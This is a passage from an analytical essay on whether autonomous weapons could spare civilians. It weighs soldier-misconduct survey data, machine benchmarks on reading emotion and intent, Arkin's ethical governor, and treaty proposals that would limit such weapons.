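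These figures could have other explanations. Frightened soldiers shoot badly, and smoke may hide the enemy. A man hit just after reloading leaves a loaded musket behind, and one who panics may go on loading without noticing that his weapon has not fired. Sharkey also mentions an estimate that soldiers in Vietnam fired over 50,000 bullets for every enemy they killed. But Heller cites a figure that 90% of American soldiers in that war shot at the enemy. If that is right, most of the bullets missed for reasons other than unwillingness to shoot, so a low hit rate is poor evidence of mercy.

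Heller overstates the Vietnam figure when he writes that nearly 90% of soldiers will kill when legally entitled to. The figure, which he takes from another chapter in *Robot Ethics*, is the share of soldiers who shot at the enemy, and some of them may have missed on purpose. If both Marshall's figure and the Vietnam figure were roughly correct, the share who fired would have risen more than fourfold in about 25 years. Human nature cannot have changed that fast, so training or the conditions of battle must have made much of the difference.

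A rifleman may also hold fire for reasons other than compassion, such as hiding, being unable to see a target, or fearing that he will give away his position. Officers have long tried to overcome whatever reluctance there is. Holmes tells of a British lieutenant in the First World War, George Roupell, who walked along the trench hitting his men on the backside with his sword to stop them from firing into the air. Because armies work to remove this reluctance, apparently with success, it cannot be a very dependable safeguard.

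### Anger towards civilians in Iraq

Heller's claim about negative emotions has better evidence. In one experiment he describes, police officers had to decide whether to shoot suspects who either had a gun or were surrendering. Anxious officers made nearly twice as many mistakes as calm ones, and shot about one in five of the surrendering suspects. Heller also cites research showing that anger makes soldiers pay less attention to new information and blame people who had nothing to do with what made them angry.

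In 2006 the American command in Iraq asked an army mental health team to study how troops treated civilians, which earlier surveys of this kind had not covered (Harben, 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*). The team anonymously surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect (JURIST, 2007, *Pentagon troop survey finds abusing Iraqi non-combatants broadly accepted*).

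*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports the soldiers' answers alongside those from a second survey a year later.

| What soldiers reported | 2006 (1,320 soldiers) | 2007 (2,195 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants in their presence | 37% | 34% |
| Damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
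| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
| Would report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% | 34% |
| Would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44% | 41% |

Heller notes that angry soldiers were more likely to hit, kick and verbally abuse non-combatants and to damage property unnecessarily. Soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely as others to hit or kick a non-combatant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. But soldiers' mental health problems may partly reflect how much fighting they had seen. When Warner and colleagues took combat experience into account in their later survey, post-traumatic stress disorder no longer predicted misconduct, and the frequency and intensity of combat predicted it best.

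An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* called anger a normal reaction to seeing friends killed and injured, and said that troops were "not acting on those thoughts". This is hard to reconcile with JURIST's report that 10% of soldiers and Marines admitted mistreating non-combatants or damaging property unnecessarily. The true share may be higher, since people tend to under-report their own misconduct even in anonymous surveys.

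The survey supports Heller's view that anger puts civilians at risk. It does not show that anger outweighs compassion, because the reported questions cover misconduct, not acts of compassion. Most of the misconduct was also far less serious than killing. To compare the two, researchers would need to know how many people soldiers had killed out of anger and how many they had spared out of compassion.

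### Empathy for one's own side

Soldiers may also feel most of their compassion for one another. More than a third of the soldiers and Marines in the 2006 survey would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life or to obtain important information about insurgents. Fewer than half of the soldiers would have reported a comrade for killing an innocent person. Loyalty could explain both answers, although some soldiers may have been unwilling to report a comrade because they feared how their unit would treat them.

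Psychologists have found a similar pattern among civilians. In *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm* (2017), Emile Bruneau, Mina Cikara and Rebecca Saxe studied how Americans felt about Arabs, Hungarians about refugees, and Greeks about Germans. People who empathised more with the other group were more willing to help its members and less willing to see them harmed. The opposite tended to be true of those who empathised more with their own group.

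These studies measured attitudes in people who were not at war, and they cannot prove that empathy for one's own group causes hostility to another. They do suggest a problem for both sides of the argument about weapons. Heller treats compassion and anger as opposing forces, but a soldier may be furious with a village because he feels deeply for a friend who died there. Making him more empathetic in general might increase his anger as well as his mercy, so it matters to the villagers whether his empathy extends to them.

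### Training soldiers to hold back

Cutright argues that armies should cultivate empathy because rules alone do not restrain soldiers enough. A checklist cannot cover everything that happens in battle, and knowing a rule does not make anyone want to follow it. Soldiers who learn only the rules may come to believe that killing is their purpose. Cutright compares them to a surgeon who is obsessed with surgery and forgets the patient's health. In his view, soldiers should fight with a just and lasting peace in mind, and empathy helps them do so by reminding them that their enemies are human.

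Cutright also wrote the article in Ethik und Militär that recommends cognitive empathy for soldiers. He admits there that too much empathy can cause dangerous hesitation and contribute to moral injury, the lasting distress of people who believe they have done, or failed to prevent, something deeply wrong. But he thinks that numbing soldiers only postpones the suffering, since some endure combat stoically and break down when they reflect on it later. He writes that armies should not suppress soldiers' empathy to protect them from moral injury, just as they do not blind soldiers to protect them from the sun's glare.

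His evidence consists mainly of individual cases, such as that of Jeff Hall, the officer who tried to help the relatives of a family killed in Iraq. Hall had to offer them only $750 in compensation, and he could not persuade an Iraqi official to remove the word "enemy" from the death certificates. He later became suicidal. The case shows how much a compassionate soldier can suffer when his superiors fail him, but it does not show whether empathy training would have made Hall or any civilian safer.

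Warner and colleagues tested a different kind of training on an American brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq. After the 2007 survey showed no improvement, the division's commander ordered a 60-to-90-minute course in battlefield ethics. Leaders at each level taught those directly below them, using film clips to start discussions in small groups. In one clip, from *Black Hawk Down*, soldiers must determine whether a child is an enemy combatant. The course covered the laws of war, the rules of engagement, coping with stress, and reporting misconduct.

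Before the training, 397 randomly selected soldiers from the brigade had answered the 2007 survey. About three months after the training, the researchers invited another random sample of 500 to take part, and 421 agreed. The share who reported damaging or destroying property unnecessarily fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. In the second group, 97% said the training had made clear how to respond to non-combatants.

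These are large differences for such a short course, but the training may not have caused all of them. There was no untrained comparison group over the same period, so changes in the fighting could have affected the results. Soldiers who had just heard from their leaders what the army expected might also have been less willing to admit misconduct. If the training worked, it probably did so mainly by making expectations clear, since little of it involved imagining what Iraqis were feeling.

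*Battlefield ethics training* describes a proposal to train soldiers with morally ambiguous scenarios in military exercises. Warner and colleagues concentrated on routine encounters with civilians because earlier work had focused on difficult dilemmas, such as whether to shoot an innocent child who might reveal the position of soldiers on a secret mission. Scharre's team faced a similar dilemma. The results from Warner and colleagues therefore suggest that leaders can improve how soldiers treat ordinary civilians, but provide little evidence about whether training can make soldiers more merciful towards people they may lawfully kill.

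## Machines that try to read people

The mother and her children are not lawful targets, so a weapon that interpreted the scene correctly would not need compassion to spare them. It would have to identify what the children are holding, interpret the mother's face, her voice and what she is shouting, and work out what she is trying to do. Researchers have tested machines on each of these tasks, with very uneven results.

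In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch treated it as settled that machines could not understand people's intentions. A reader of the politics blog Duck of Minerva objected at the time that the report was full of unsupported assertions about what machines cannot do. "How do we know a robot could not understand intentions?" the reader asked, adding that nobody had said how well soldiers usually understand them. A good deal of evidence about machines has appeared since then, when there was little.

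### Seeing what the children are holding

Public scores for telling real guns from toys are hard to find, and the nearest recent test is about knives. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) describes a system that British police use to identify seized knives. An officer uploads a photograph, and the system ranks a catalogue of 25,250 images, covering 543 kinds of knife, by how closely they match. It gets a perfect score only if all the images of the right knife come first. It scored 86.5% on moderately difficult photographs and 65.3% on hard ones, in which the knife was often partly hidden, badly lit or at an odd angle. Adding about 125,000 other images to the catalogue lowered these scores by less than two points.

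The quality of the photograph therefore mattered much more than the number of objects the system had to choose from. A toy rifle in the hands of a running child, half behind a wall at dusk, would also be hard to identify in a photograph. The police have an easier task in one respect, because they already know that the object is a knife and only need to know which one. A perfect copy of a gun would look real both on camera and to a soldier, so recognizing it as a toy would require other evidence, such as how the child handles it.

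A detector that judges only by shape can mistake a harmless object for a gun, as happened at a school in Maryland. One evening in October 2025, sixteen-year-old Taki Allen was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. He put the empty bag in his pocket, and minutes later police officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. The Baltimore Banner reports that a detection system had flagged the bag. The system, made by the company Omnilert, searches images from 7,000 school cameras for guns.

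Omnilert's reviewers judged that the picture showed a gun and forwarded it to the school district. The district's security office saw that there was no weapon and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know this and contacted the school's police officer. Allen, who had also seen the picture, said it looked like a bag of chips. The company said it still looked like a gun to most people, and blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way Allen held it.

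The software and Omnilert's reviewers made the same mistake because they were judging the same picture. Anyone standing next to Allen would have known that he was having a snack. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same product but sends its alerts only to security staff, who can show the principal a picture, ask who the student is, and contact the parents if the student was playing with a toy weapon. The county's head of school security says it has had no false positives, so it apparently does not count toys as false alarms. Its method relies on asking people who know the student, which a patrol in a foreign village can rarely do.

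Newer systems called vision-language models take in images and text and can describe a whole scene in ordinary sentences, instead of only searching it for guns. Their descriptions depend on how people instruct them. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026), researchers told a model to mention weapons, fire, vehicles or injuries only if it saw them. The model ended 91% of its descriptions by stating that none were visible, sometimes just after describing a gun. With a more neutral instruction, only 6% contained any such denial.

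### Reading the mother's face and voice

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) write in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* that machines now match people at recognising emotions from video, sound and text, even in natural settings. But *Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested current models on clips in which some of the usual evidence was missing or degraded, and every model scored below 50 out of 100 on F1. This measure is high only if a system both finds most of the cases it is looking for and is usually right when it reports one.

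Sound made a large difference when the details of the face were unclear. One of Google's smaller Gemini models scored 49.8 with sound and 37.3 without it, and a model from the Chinese Qwen family fell from 46.8 to 30.8. This is fairly encouraging for the toy-gun case, since a mother whose face is too far away to read may still be loud enough to hear.

These scores usually measure how often a machine's answers match what observers thought they saw or what an actor was told to express. A machine can match the observers' judgements every time and still be wrong about what the person felt. In a 2019 review of research on faces, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded that people express the same emotion differently in different cultures and situations, and that one expression can accompany several emotions. Binetti and colleagues found that many of the faces people created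 to show fear resembled a typical angry face. A machine trained on such judgements will probably learn the same confusion.

Correctly recognizing fear would reveal little about whether a person is a threat. An attacker running at a patrol may be as frightened as a mother running to her children, so the soldier or machine also has to know what the person is afraid of. Face reading is therefore less important to the argument about weapons than Human Rights Watch suggests. A system that could not identify the mother's emotion might still infer that she was trying to reach her children.

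### Understanding what she shouts

Machines are good at turning speech into text, even from difficult recordings. Mustafa and Husain also tested several systems on 27 publicly released videos from British police officers' body cameras, 118 minutes in all. The best system got only 5.7% of the words wrong, but it attributed 27.7% of the utterances to the wrong kind of speaker, for example an officer instead of a member of the public. Such an error would matter in the toy-gun case, where "put it down" could be the mother shouting to her children or a soldier shouting to her.

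The same systems also had to list the events in each video, such as a search or an arrest, and give their times. The best system had an F1 score of 63.1, and 13.6% of the events it reported were unsupported by the recording, according to a second program. The general-purpose models did worse, and up to 29.5% of the events they reported were unsupported. All the systems did badly on the three recordings of mostly shouting or crowd noise, with F1 scores from 37.8 to 49.7. Three recordings are too few for a firm estimate, but a firefight would be louder than any of them, and the mother might be speaking a language that machines have had much less training material for.

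A machine that transcribes the mother's words correctly can still misclassify them. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, a program labelled lines of speech as threats. Its first definition of a threat included giving orders, and it labelled 715 lines, many of them ordinary commands in film dialogue. Limiting the definition to threats of violence reduced the number to 129. The mother is giving an order when she yells at her children to stop, so under the first definition her attempt to protect them would have been labelled a threat. The error was easy to correct once someone noticed it, but a weapon's designers would have to notice it before the weapon was used.

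### Which goal explains her movements?

Knowing that a woman is running, and even what she is shouting, still leaves open what she wants. One method for finding out is inverse planning. An ordinary planning program starts with a goal and works out which movements would achieve it. Inverse planning runs the other way, starting with the movements and working out which goal would best explain them:

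1. The program lists goals the person might have.
2. For each goal, it uses a planner to estimate how someone with that goal would probably move.
3. It compares these estimates with what the person actually does.
4. It combines the result with how likely each goal was beforehand.

The calculation follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence:

P(goal | movements) ∝ P(movements | goal) × P(goal)

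Chris Baker, Joshua Tenenbaum and Rebecca Saxe, the critic of simulation theory, published an influential version of inverse planning in 2009. They showed people simple animations of a figure moving around obstacles and asked them to judge its goal. Their program gave similar answers.

Some invented numbers show how the method might work in the toy-gun case. Suppose the program considers two goals, reaching the children and attacking the soldier, and starts by treating them as equally likely. The woman runs towards the soldier, with the children directly between them. She is equally likely to do this with either goal, so the odds stay even. Then one child darts to the left and she turns to follow. If a mother would do this nine times out of ten and an attacker one time in ten, the odds are now nine to one that she wants to reach the children.

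The program reaches this result without anything resembling fear. It calculates where a person with a certain goal would go, which is the part of simulation that machines and people can share. But the result also depends on the program's starting assumptions. If it had started by treating an attack as nine times more likely than a rescue, the same turn would only have made the two equally likely. The soldiers who shot the Israeli hostages in Gaza had a similar problem, because they expected a trick and discounted good evidence against it.

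The program can also only choose among the goals on its list. If nobody has included "stopping a soldier from misunderstanding a game", it will pick something else. Systems trained on large amounts of text and video can help by suggesting goals themselves. *IntentVLM* (2026) describes one that watches video from a robot's point of view. One part proposes a varied set of intentions the person might have, and a second ranks them to find the most plausible. The researchers report that it predicted intentions more accurately than the standard video models they compared it with.

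### How well machines follow a scene

General-purpose models still have difficulty inferring intentions from video. In *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026), six of seven models scored between 70.5% and 86% on a set of control questions, but 32.5 to 50.5 percentage points lower on the corresponding questions in the main test. The researchers also wrote 50 pairs of questions about the same videos, with one question in a pair concerning, for example, physical motion and the other someone's intention. Three models did about equally well on both halves of the pairs, and the differences of 4 to 8 points could easily be due to chance.

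Fifty pairs are too few to rule out a modest difference. But if machines misread intentions because they lack human feelings, one would expect them to do much worse on intentions than on falling or colliding objects. The result suggests that machines have broader trouble following what happens in a video.

A smaller study tested a task closer to the soldier's. *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (2026) compared how well people and machines could predict, from 100 recordings of passers-by, who would interact with a robot. People who saw the video averaged an F1 score of 0.77, and the best of them reached 0.90. Small models that could run on the robot itself scored between 0.40 and 0.44. When the recordings showed only a moving skeleton, people fell to 0.57 and the best program, trained for the task, scored 0.49. People did better in both versions, but their lead was much smaller when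 they could see only how someone moved. They were also not especially reliable, since about three in ten of the passers-by they expected to interact with the robot did not.

Models can also read too much purpose into a scene. *VISTA* (2026) found that they did best on interactions with obvious physical signs, such as contact between two people, and struggled when they had to infer an emotion or a thought. When a scene had both social and physical signals, they tended to favour the social interpretation. Such a model might attribute a hostile purpose to a woman who is only running, or a friendly one to an attacker.

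What a person is doing with an object matters as much as the object, because civilians lose their legal protection by committing hostile acts. Machines have also had trouble recognising actions. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey of systems that interpret video from a wearer's point of view, reports that a model called LaViLa scored 74.3% on nouns but only 46.6% on verbs. It had learned to recognise objects and guess the action from them, so it might assume that a child with a rifle is aiming it. When researchers trained a version of the model on subtly wrong descriptions, its accuracy on verbs rose by 34 percentage points, so a large part of the weakness had come from how the model was trained.

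### Knowing what people feel without feeling it

Machines do far better when they read a description of the scene. Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, five standard tests of emotional intelligence. Each model took each test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81% correct answers, compared with 56% for the people psychologists had originally tried the tests on.

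In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to choose how Alfonso most likely feels. The best of the five answers is relief. Other questions involve choosing how to calm an upset colleague, or identifying which two emotions a person felt at a concert. The models may have seen some of these questions in training, since several of the tests are online in full. But ChatGPT-4 also wrote new questions, and when 467 people took both versions, the new tests were about as difficult as the originals, which would be hard to achieve by memory alone.

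These results contradict the blunter wording that Human Rights Watch used in 2025, but not the more careful sentence by Guarini and Bello. If language models have no feelings, then programs without feelings can predict how people will feel better than the average test-taker can, at least from a written description.

The tests leave out the part of the task that soldiers find hardest, because someone has already watched the scene and put the important facts into words. One of the tests, the Geneva Emotional Competence Test, has a section on recognising emotions from non-verbal signs, but Schlegel and colleagues did not use it. Human Rights Watch's account of the toy-gun case would be just as easy for a language model, because it includes three facts that a weapon would have to discover: the woman is the children's mother, she is frightened, and the guns are toys.

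### Keeping track of what the mother knows

A mother may run because she knows something that a soldier watching her does not. Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test whether people can track such differences in knowledge. In one task, somebody finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker has to say what that person thinks is inside. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many tasks of this kind as six-year-old children. The older GPT-3.5 often passed the original task but failed when a researcher made the bag transparent, apparently because it had learned how such stories usually end.

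Scores also vary with the version of the test. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) cites a result from the same researcher, Michal Kosinski, in which GPT-3.5 got 93% of false-belief tasks right, about the level of a nine-year-old. GPT-3.5 scored higher than its successor, probably more because the tests changed than because the models' abilities differ.

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, therefore replaced the stories with a game. Two copies of the same model each receive a profession and a list of four words, and they have to choose the same word without communicating. One word suits the first player's profession, another suits the second player's, a third loosely suits both, and the fourth is a common word unrelated to either.

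In one version, only the first player knows the other's profession. The second player cannot guess the first player's word, so the first should choose the word that suits the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this almost every time. Most of the 13 other models, which were much smaller, did so in only 20% to 30% of games. When neither player knew the other's profession, both should have chosen the unrelated word, but even Gemini struggled unless it was instructed to consider what the other player knew. The models often erred by treating their private knowledge as shared.

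A weapon that made this mistake while unsure whether the guns were real would assume that the mother was unsure too. It would miss her reason for running and might mistake her for someone hurrying to join two armed companions. The strongest model in the study could keep track of who knew what, which suggests that the difficulty is not permanent. But it did so in a word game whose instructions spelled out what each player knew. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another test, based on conversations between speakers with different information, in which strong models still did worse than people, especially on false beliefs.

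### Combatants and civilians on paper

Several groups have tested language models on the law of war. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military rules. The two best, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, averaged 95.4%, and the strongest models did well on questions about hostile intent. In one question, though, the soldier's unit has already identified hostile intent, and the model only has to say how much force the rules allow. A model could answer correctly without being able to tell whether a person on camera is hostile.

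*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested models on a task that required more interpretation. The models read short descriptions of real events in Nigeria and Cameroon and sorted them into six categories, including battles and violence against civilians. Four small general-purpose models classified between 62% and 79% of the events correctly. Two models that the researchers had trained on African conflict reports reached 94% to 97%.

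The errors followed patterns. One general model, Gemma, labelled 18% of the battles as violence against civilians but never labelled violence against civilians as a battle. Adding loaded phrases to a description changed the general models' answers in up to two thirds of the Cameroonian cases. The specially trained models largely ignored such phrases. But in Nigeria they were still 36.5% more likely to treat violence as legitimate when state forces committed it than when other armed groups did in the same tactical circumstances. Soldiers also judge people by the group they seem to belong to, and these models showed the same bias even after training on thousands of human reports.

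Model size may matter a great deal for a weapon that cannot rely on a connection to a distant data centre. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on decisions in 136 situations from real wars since 1945. The large commercial models mostly stayed within the law, but small models of the kind that could run on field equipment broke it in up to nearly 70% of cases. Models performed much worse when the researchers removed information from the descriptions. They broke the law less often when they had to set out their reasoning first, although this takes time that a patrol may not have.

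### When almost everyone is harmless

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags. In an invented example, 1,000 people approach a checkpoint and 10 of them are attackers. A detector classifies 95% of the attackers and 95% of the harmless people correctly. The expected results are:

| | Flagged as attackers | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 attackers | 9.5 | 0.5 |
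| 990 harmless people | 49.5 | 940.5 |

The detector flags about 59 people, of whom only 16% are attackers. An officer who hears that it is "95% accurate" could easily assume that a flagged person is 95% likely to be an attacker. An alarm is a reason to look more closely, but it would fall far short of the grounds the law requires for an attack. The weapon's firing rule determines whether it shoots after an alarm.

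A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. If another detector, equally accurate and with independent errors, examines the 59 people, it will flag about 11 or 12 of them, and 78% of those will be attackers. With the second check, though, about one attacker in ten goes undetected. In Baltimore County the first human check added little because Omnilert's reviewers saw the same misleading picture as the software. For the mother, a microphone would be a better second check than another camera.

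Soldiers at a checkpoint face the same arithmetic, so it does not favour people over machines.

### Could a technical fix ever work?

If relating to people means sharing their feelings, no test score can refute the 2012 claim that technological fixes could not give weapons the ability to relate to people. But a weapon that detected cues like the mother's would spare the family whether or not it shared their feelings, and the claim that machines could never detect such cues now looks wrong.

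Language models without any known feelings infer emotions from descriptions better than most people do. Inverse planning infers goals from movements without any emotional step. Better training greatly improved a model's grasp of what people do with objects, and the paired questions gave no sign that intentions pose a special barrier. Many of the poor results come from small or older models, so they probably underestimate what the best machines can do. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, written in the same year as *Losing Humanity*, Briggs made the safer prediction that nothing in principle prevented a solution, although it might be far in the future.

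No published test has shown a machine handling the whole scene. Like the exhausted recruit, a machine would face a small chance of error at each step, and those chances add up. A good system could reduce the problem by using one kind of evidence to make up for another, as sound made up for unclear faces. But in combat, smoke, distance, noise and people running behind walls can spoil every kind of evidence at once.

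A weapon would also encounter people unlike those in its training data. Muki and Owolabi's general models did worse on Cameroon than on Nigeria, although the countries are neighbours and the task was the same. Children's games, mourning customs and ways of greeting a patrol differ at least as much from place to place. *IntentQA (2026)*, a test of whether machines understand intentions in video, includes five sets of altered questions because models can get the right answer through accidental patterns in the material. Weapon testers can make such alterations only for the differences they think of.

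### Fighters who want to be misread

Fighters try to cause mistakes, and most tests leave this out. Human Rights Watch quoted the political scientist Armin Krishnan, who warned that insurgents could easily trick robots by hiding their weapons or exploiting the machines' limitations. In the inverse-planning example, the woman's turn towards the child was strong evidence of a rescue because an attacker would rarely make it. If attackers learn how the program works and make such a turn six times out of ten, the same movement raises the probability of a rescue only from 50% to 60%, which gives innocent mothers much less protection.

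Briggs illustrates the problem with an imaginary robot that must not knock down a red tower of drink cans. A dishonest operator tells it that its sensor is faulty and the tower is green, so it drives into the tower. The designers program it to rely on its sensors, and the operator then claims that the owner has given the tower away. Finally, they build a robot that ignores whatever it is told by anyone who has given it a forbidden order. Nobody can trick this robot, but an honest user who mixes up the towers and gives a forbidden order cannot correct the mistake. A weapon that ignored every shouted explanation would be just as hard to fool, but the mother could not convince it that the guns were toys.

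Soldiers are also easy to deceive, as Heller points out, so this does not show that people would do better. But soldiers vary, whereas identical weapons run the same program, so a trick that works on one weapon will probably work on all of them until somebody changes the software.

### High scores and unknown reliability

In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue that companies mostly test their models in controlled conditions, which reveal little about how a system behaves in a hurried military operation. They discuss programs that help people choose targets, and want states to test the whole setup, including the data, the operators and the pace of work. Their argument applies at least as strongly to a weapon that acts alone, since its makers would have to know in advance how it behaves in places where they have never tested it.

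Using a system in the field does not necessarily show how accurate it is. Police forces across Britain have used the knife-recognition system that Mustafa and Husain describe, including in two rounds of a national campaign against knife crime, but nobody has measured how often it is right there. An officer can at least compare the result with the knife on the table. Taki Allen could tell reporters that the detector had made a mistake, but a harmless person killed by an autonomous weapon could not, and the mistake might go unrecorded, as soldiers' mistakes may.

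## Machines that hold fire without compassion

A weapon that fired only in a few narrow circumstances would spare most families, even if it could not understand people or tell a game from an ambush. Engineers and lawyers have proposed several ways to build in such restraint, including a program that vetoes unlawful attacks, a high standard of proof, bans on certain targets and places, and imitation emotions.

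### The ethical governor

Arkin's ethical governor, one of the technical fixes that Human Rights Watch rejected in 2012, takes its name from the device that kept steam engines within safe limits. Other parts of the robot find targets and propose attacks, and the governor lets each attack through or blocks it. It works only after a human being has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the steps:

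1. **Evidence.** The program turns data from sensors, maps and orders into short statements, such as that the target is close to a hospital.
2. **Certainty.** If the robot has not identified the target with enough certainty, it may not fire. It can move to get a better view.
3. **Prohibitions.** The program compares the statements with a list of what the law of war and the rules of engagement forbid. A single violation blocks the attack.
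4. **Obligations.** It checks whether the rules of engagement require an attack on this target. If they do not, the robot holds fire.
5. **Collateral harm.** It searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and firing positions for the combination most likely to hit the target with the least harm to civilians. If the harm would still be out of proportion to the target's military importance, the robot holds fire.

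The fourth step is stricter than the law. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, point out that the law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to. They worry that autonomous weapons, even ones that obeyed the law perfectly, would use all the force it allows. The governor would avoid some of this because it needs an instruction to attack as well as permission. But commanders write the instructions and could require attacks on a whole category of target.

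Arkin and colleagues tested the governor in simulations. In one, loosely based on a real event, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside an area where it had permission to attack. The drone's controller proposed an attack, as it did for every enemy it identified, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. Sharkey had used a similar scene as an example of when killing is inappropriate, and the program got the humane result without representing grief. It would also have blocked the attack if the soldiers had been setting up mortars among the graves, and this prohibition would not have protected them if they had been burying their dead in an unmarked field.

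### One family, four descriptions

The toy-gun case shows how much the governor depends on the labels it receives. Suppose the rules of engagement require the robot to attack armed enemy fighters in the area. The mother and children behave the same way in every row of this table, and only the description changes.

| Description the governor receives | What it does |
|---|---|
| Two armed fighters, and a third running to join them | Allows the attack |
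| Two armed fighters, and a civilian woman nearby | Looks for a way to shoot the two without hitting her |
| Two possible fighters, with too little certainty | Holds fire and seeks a better view |
| Two children with toys, and their mother | Holds fire, because there is no lawful target |

In the second row, a check meant to protect civilians may save the mother but still let the robot kill her children. The legal rules are the same throughout, so adding more would not help.

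Arkin and colleagues acknowledged this dependence. They assumed that a robot could identify targets accurately and measure its own uncertainty, but said that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expected machines to overtake people eventually, because machines can combine more kinds of sensor and more viewpoints. Until then, the governor helps in the toy-gun case mainly by blocking action on a doubtful label (the third row), and its designers still have to decide how much doubt is enough to block action.

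### A weapon with no life to lose

A robot might hold fire without compassion because, as Sassóli argues, it has no survival instinct and so can risk waiting. A simple calculation shows how much difference waiting could make.

Let p be the probability that a person is about to attack, K the cost of killing a harmless person, and L the cost of not stopping an attacker. Firing is a mistake only if the person is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)K. Holding fire is a mistake only if the person is an attacker, so its expected cost is pL. Firing is the less costly choice when pL > (1 − p)K, which rearranges to:

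p > K/(K + L)

The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | K | L | Fire only if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A soldier who values his own life and a stranger's equally | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| A robot on its own | 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| A robot guarding five soldiers | 10 | 50 | 0.17 |
| A robot on its own, whose commander cares little about local people | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Suppose the exhausted recruit thinks there is a 40% chance that the boys' rifles are real. If he values all lives equally, he should hold fire. If fear makes him count his own life double, L rises to 20, the threshold falls to 0.33, and he shoots. A lone robot with the same 40% estimate would hold fire. It would have recognized the family no better than he did, so restraint can make up for poor recognition.

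Waiting also brings new evidence. A few seconds later the mother may have reached the boys, or one of them may have thrown down his rifle and run off. The formula compares only firing now with never firing, so it understates the case for waiting when delay would do little harm.

However, a weapon's ability to wait doesn't protect anyone unless it also has better evidence about its target. The ICRC describes mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. An anti-personnel mine feels no fear or anger and can wait for years, but it will kill a child who steps on it because it responds only to pressure.

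The robot loses its advantage when it guards other people. In the third row, it would shoot the boys if the probability that they were attackers reached 40%. Civilians whom an attacker might kill raise L in the same way, so the robot would be most restrained when alone and least restrained on a patrol or at a crowded checkpoint. The law limits this reasoning, since a 17% chance that someone is an attacker is hardly sufficient grounds for attacking them. Designers could add a minimum probability below which the weapon never fires, however many people it guards.

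Commanders choose K, and they may set it too low. Heller argues that the people who program and activate a weapon are likely to be less stressed and less angry than soldiers in combat, because they work away from the fighting. They might therefore choose a more humane value than a frightened recruit would. But an army that cares little for the other side's civilians could calmly choose a low one. Commanders could also raise L if robots were expensive, or if the enemy learned to take advantage of robots that hold fire by always shooting first.

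A high threshold helps only if a weapon's probability estimates are accurate. Suppose one estimates a 95% chance of attack for each person in a group, but only 60% of them are attackers. It will shoot them all, because 95% exceeds the lone robot's threshold of 91%, and four in ten of the people it shoots will be harmless.

### Simpler limits

Some proposed limits require no judgement about anyone's intentions. The simplest is to forbid autonomous weapons from targeting people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a treaty clause against weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The CCW is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva.

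Under this rule, nothing the mother or her children did could trigger the weapon, however badly it misread them. They could still die if they were standing next to a tank it attacked. The rule also doesn't protect the tank's crew. It limits which targets a weapon may attack, but doesn't require mercy toward enemy soldiers.

The ICRC would also limit targets to objects that are military by nature, because the use of other objects can change. An army may lawfully attack a civilian bus while it is carrying troops, but by the time the weapon strikes, the bus may be taking people to work.

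A second limit is to keep the weapons away from civilians. The ICRC writes that most autonomous weapons already operate only where there are no civilians, or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the United Nations group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. It would also confine each weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

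These limits avoid the toy-gun case by keeping the weapon out of such situations. This works well for a ship defending itself at sea, but it helps little when an army wants a robot to patrol a village, where civilians are always present.

A third option would allow a weapon near people but let it fire only at someone who had fired first. Toy guns do not fire bullets, so the family would be safe even if the toys looked exactly like real guns. The armed child whom Human Rights Watch describes would also be safe as long as he only pointed his gun. This rule depends on whether someone has fired, which sensors might detect, rather than on a judgement about intentions.

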